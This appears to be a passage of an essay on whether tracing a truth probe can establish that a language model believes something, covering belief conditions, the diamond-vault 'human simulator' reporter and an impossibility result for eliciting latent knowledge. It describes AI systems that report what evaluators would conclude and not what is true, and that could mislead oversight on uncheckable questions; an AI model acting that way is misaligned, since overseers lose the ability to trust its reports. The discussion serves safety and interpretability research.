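Even a perfect detector could raise a false alarm when an honest statement on a new topic uses unusual components. It would also miss the problem if the probe already read likelihood or common opinion on the trusted statements, because that would be the usual reason for the probe's scores. EleutherAI got better results from methods that evaluated whole batches of inputs together, but those methods don't identify which statement's score to distrust.

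## Can a trace establish that the model believes something?

A trace can't establish by itself that the model believes something. It shows how a probe's score arose, but whether the score indicates a belief also depends on what makes an internal state a belief. Philosophers have proposed conditions for this, and a trace is good evidence on only some of them. Together with other tests, a trace can make belief a better explanation of the score than the alternatives.

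### Conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a model's internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on topics where the model should have learned the facts. If a model has beliefs, the true ones should help explain why it performs well. But test sets can include only settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40 to 60% accurate once they added negated sentences.

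Coherence means that the probe's readings are logically consistent. A probe that scores "Paris is in France" as true should score "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe can't score both "even" and "odd" as true. As with CCS, though, a coherent probe could still be tracking what most Westerners believe.

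Uniformity means that the same way of reading the activations works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then a probe fitted to one subject would be little help with another. A method that correctly predicted which layer to read for each kind of statement would also be uniform, so they don't require a single direction.

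Use means that the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". A switch to the newspaper would be evidence of use. The condition is hard to test in general because the effect that would indicate use depends on the model's aims. A model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but they lead it to different answers than an honest model would give.

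*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech. Representation is a broader notion than belief. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion.

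Harding's test of use is stricter than removing one probe's direction. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so the intervention has to make every plausible successful probe less certain while leaving other information intact. Harding measures uncertainty by entropy. Suppose two probes each give a statement a 0.9 probability of being true, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If an intervention moves one probe to 0.5, its entropy rises to 1 bit. But if the other probe still returns 0.9, the later layers may still have access to the information, and an unchanged answer would not rule out that the model uses it.

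An activation misrepresents a property if it leads later layers to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, since any representation of truth can assign the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

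Each condition needs more than one kind of evidence:

| Condition | What a trace can show | What takes behaviour or more probing | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether recall of the relevant fact raises the score | How often the score is right on known facts | Accuracy on questions that people can't answer |
| Coherence | Whether a statement and its negation draw on the same recalled fact | Whether their scores fit together | Which of two coherent views the probe reads, if they agree on every testable statement |
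| Uniformity | Whether the same components set the score on different subjects | Whether one probe works on all of them | Whether it will work on a subject nobody has tested |
| Use | Which later components read the signal, if the trace continues past the probe | Whether changing the signal changes the model's answers and advice | Whether those changes suit a belief, if the model's aims are unknown |
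| Misrepresentation | Where an error entered, such as a failed recall | Whether correcting the signal improves the answer | Whether the state means "true" or something else with the same causes and effects |

### The case that a trace is evidence of belief

Suppose a prompt reads "The museum closes on Mondays. Today is Monday. The museum is open today," and a truth probe gives the last sentence a low score. The trace leads to heads that compare today with the closing day, so the score comes from an inference rather than from the sentence's style or topic. Changing "Today is Monday" to "Today is Tuesday" raises the score through the same heads, so the signal that the probe reads responds to evidence. If researchers then push that signal back down, the model advises a visitor to stay at home, so the signal also influences a decision.

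A person's belief that the museum is closed would have similar causes and effects, and measuring a probe's accuracy could not reveal any of them.

Some theories of representation support this argument. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal states that relate to the world in useful ways, such as by correlating with it, and that interact in internal processes to perform a task. Learning and natural selection help explain why such states arise. On this view, a trace and an ablation give evidence about the properties that make a state a representation.

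One objection is that developers train language models to produce suitable text, not to track the truth. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that the models represent a class of appropriate linguistic outputs, constructed by their makers, rather than the world directly. His claim is about whole models, so it doesn't rule out internal states that track facts. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar objection by distinguishing a system's goal from its means. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Likewise, a model may track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose.

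### The human simulator

A more serious objection is that knowing where a signal comes from does not settle what it is about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a diamond vault, an example Christiano used again in 2022. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts the camera footage. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge.

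Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

If a thief takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a perfect fake image, the direct translator answers "No" when asked whether the diamond is still in the room, and the human simulator answers "Yes".

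Mallen and colleagues study the same problem in language models, with a probe in place of the reporter. The human simulator's "Yes" depends on the predicted footage, which the predictor could produce only by predicting that the thief would put up a fake image. A trace of that answer would therefore lead back to the predictor's information about the theft, just as it would for the direct translator, even though only the direct translator's answer is about the diamond.

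### Does the route give the simulator away?

The two reporters may still differ in how they get from that knowledge to the answer. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, "downstream" of everything else. The human simulator needs this footage, while the direct translator needs only the earlier variables that describe the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for the total computation needed to produce the variables it reads. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

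Suppose the predictor works through events in ten steps. The theft comes at step 7, and at step 10 the footage shows the fake image tearing. The direct translator can answer after step 7, but the human simulator needs step 10 to predict whether a person would notice, so the penalty favours the direct translator.

Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Suppose the tampering comes at step 3 and the theft at step 7. After step 3, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is safe. A reporter that predicts human opinion can stop at step 3, while the direct translator has to continue to step 7. More generally, a bad reporter could answer "Yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves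 computation during training, the penalty can favour the bad reporter.

If tracing a truth probe leads to late components that predict the model's output, there is reason to doubt that the probe tracks the facts. But a route that avoids those components doesn't show that the probe tracks the facts, because an early layer may already have computed what people will think.

### What behaviour can't guarantee

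Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable, given its own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that its evaluator considers most probable. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. An agent that learns to judge code and one that learns to predict the engineer's labels behave identically until they meet a bug that the engineer would miss.

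They proved that training may produce the evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent, as measured by the training objective, is an evaluation simulator.

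The first result shows what may happen but doesn't estimate how often. It also concerns training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using evidence from inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. However, a probe doesn't automatically supply that evidence. When it is trained on statements that people have labelled correctly, the same ambiguity remains, because the probe could have learned to detect either the truth or what the labellers would say.

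Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a way to look for a human simulator directly. Such a reporter has to reason as a person would, so it should contain a description of how people think. One could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations and see how much they help. For a truth probe, one could similarly check whether the components that contribute to its score also drive the model's predictions of what people will say. Overlap would not prove that the probe tracks human opinion, because people are often right and the model may use its own representation of the facts to predict their answers.

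Labels on components can also make an origin look more informative than it is. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant points out that a neuron that fires on French text may be responding to something much more specific that occurs only in French text. The same participant worries that an explanation of 90% of a model's performance could leave out everything relevant to safety. Similarly, an attribution could account for 90% of a probe's score on ordinary statements and omit the part that matters when truth and human opinion differ.

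A trace can still be useful, although these arguments show that a signal's origin alone is not enough to establish belief. Unlike the direct translator, the human simulator needs a model of the person who is watching. The two signals should also have different effects. A system deciding whether to chase the thief should rely on where the diamond is, whatever people believe about it.

### A probe that fires on a misconception

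Suppose a probe gives "Bats are blind." a high score. When the user asks the model to reason first, it recalls that bats have working eyes and concludes that the statement is false. There are at least three explanations:

- The model represented the misconception as true and changed its view when it reasoned.
- The probe reads what people commonly say, and the model represented the statement as false all along.
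- The model has no settled view, and the short prompt brings up the saying while the longer one brings up the facts.

The correction alone is consistent with all three. A change of view within one prompt doesn't count against belief, since people also change their minds as they think. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time.

Some results would suggest that the model believes the statement. Researchers could put evidence before it, such as "Bats have working eyes, and some find fruit by sight," without saying whether the statement is true. The score should fall, and the trace should show that the evidence lowered it by changing the fact the model recalls or how the model compares the statement with that fact. An equally long sentence about bats' wings should have little effect. The researchers could then ask the model whether a bright lamp will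 disturb a colony. If the model answers that the lamp won't because bats can't see it, and lowering the signal changes this answer, then the model was treating bats as blind. That would be a misrepresentation in Harding's sense, and good evidence for a mistaken belief.

Other results would count against it. The score might stay high after the model has reasoned, even though the model's answers and its advice about the lamp both assume that bats can see. The trace might also lead to components that respond to popular opinion. To test this, the prompt could describe an island where everyone says that bats see well but nobody has ever encountered a bat. The islanders' opinion is no evidence about bats, so if it lowers the score through those components, the probe is probably detecting what people say.

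Some plausible findings wouldn't settle whether the model believes a claim. The trace might lead only to an MLP that writes "blind" at the word "Bats", which could be retrieving either a false fact or a familiar saying. The probe's score might also fall after the reasoning because an attention head copies the verdict from the words "so this is false". Researchers could check for copying by reversing the verdict and leaving the evidence unchanged. If the score changes with the verdict, the probe isn't responding to the evidence.

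The third explanation, that the model has no settled view, depends mainly on whether the probe's scores are coherent. If "Bats are blind." scores high and "Bats cannot see." scores low in otherwise identical prompts, neither score is strong evidence of what the model believes. A trace could explain the conflict by showing that the two wordings trigger different recalls, but it would not settle what the model believes.

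Even the best evidence that a probe tracks the model's beliefs could also be explained by the probe tracking what a well-informed person would conclude. Such a probe would also respond to evidence about bats' eyes, and the model might well follow that person's view when it gives advice. The bat example can't distinguish the two explanations, because well-informed people are right about bats. Researchers would need cases in which the model has information that the well-informed person lacks. They can create some by giving the model a document that contradicts what this person could know, but they can't do this for questions whose answers nobody can check.

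### Is talk of belief dispensable?

An engineer who wants a reliable probe needs to know when it will fail, and may see no need to settle whether the model believes anything. If a trace shows that the probe fails whenever its score comes from components that recall common sayings, the engineer can flag those scores.

Christiano and colleagues come close to this view. They offer no formal definition of knowledge and argue that useful work doesn't require one, because the proposals they examine fail in cases where the model already clearly "knows" better. One informal sign of knowledge they list is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with a fact, and that this correlation causes the model to perform better. A trace and an ablation can partly test for this without any theory of belief. Harding mentions the more radical possibility that all explanations in terms of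 representation are mistaken, which would leave only the low-level mechanics and the input-output behaviour to describe.

The reply is that researchers can't say when a probe fails without saying what it should detect. Suppose the model states that bats are blind and the probe gives the statement a high score. A probe meant to detect truth has failed here, but one meant to detect lies may have succeeded, because a model that represents the statement as true is mistaken rather than lying. To count a lie detector's failures, researchers therefore need some account of what the model represents as true.

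Researchers could avoid the word "belief" by saying only that the state responds to evidence, stays consistent across wordings and guides the model's advice. But this list closely resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, so it still expresses the same idea. They would have little reason to object to dropping the word, since they attribute beliefs only where doing so is useful and accept that language models may have no state that meets their conditions.

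How much the concept of belief matters depends on what the probe is used for. To monitor answers they can check, people need only a reliable record of when the probe is wrong, and a trace can help explain those errors. No such record exists for questions people can't check, so trusting the probe on them requires evidence that it detects the same thing as it does on questions people can check.
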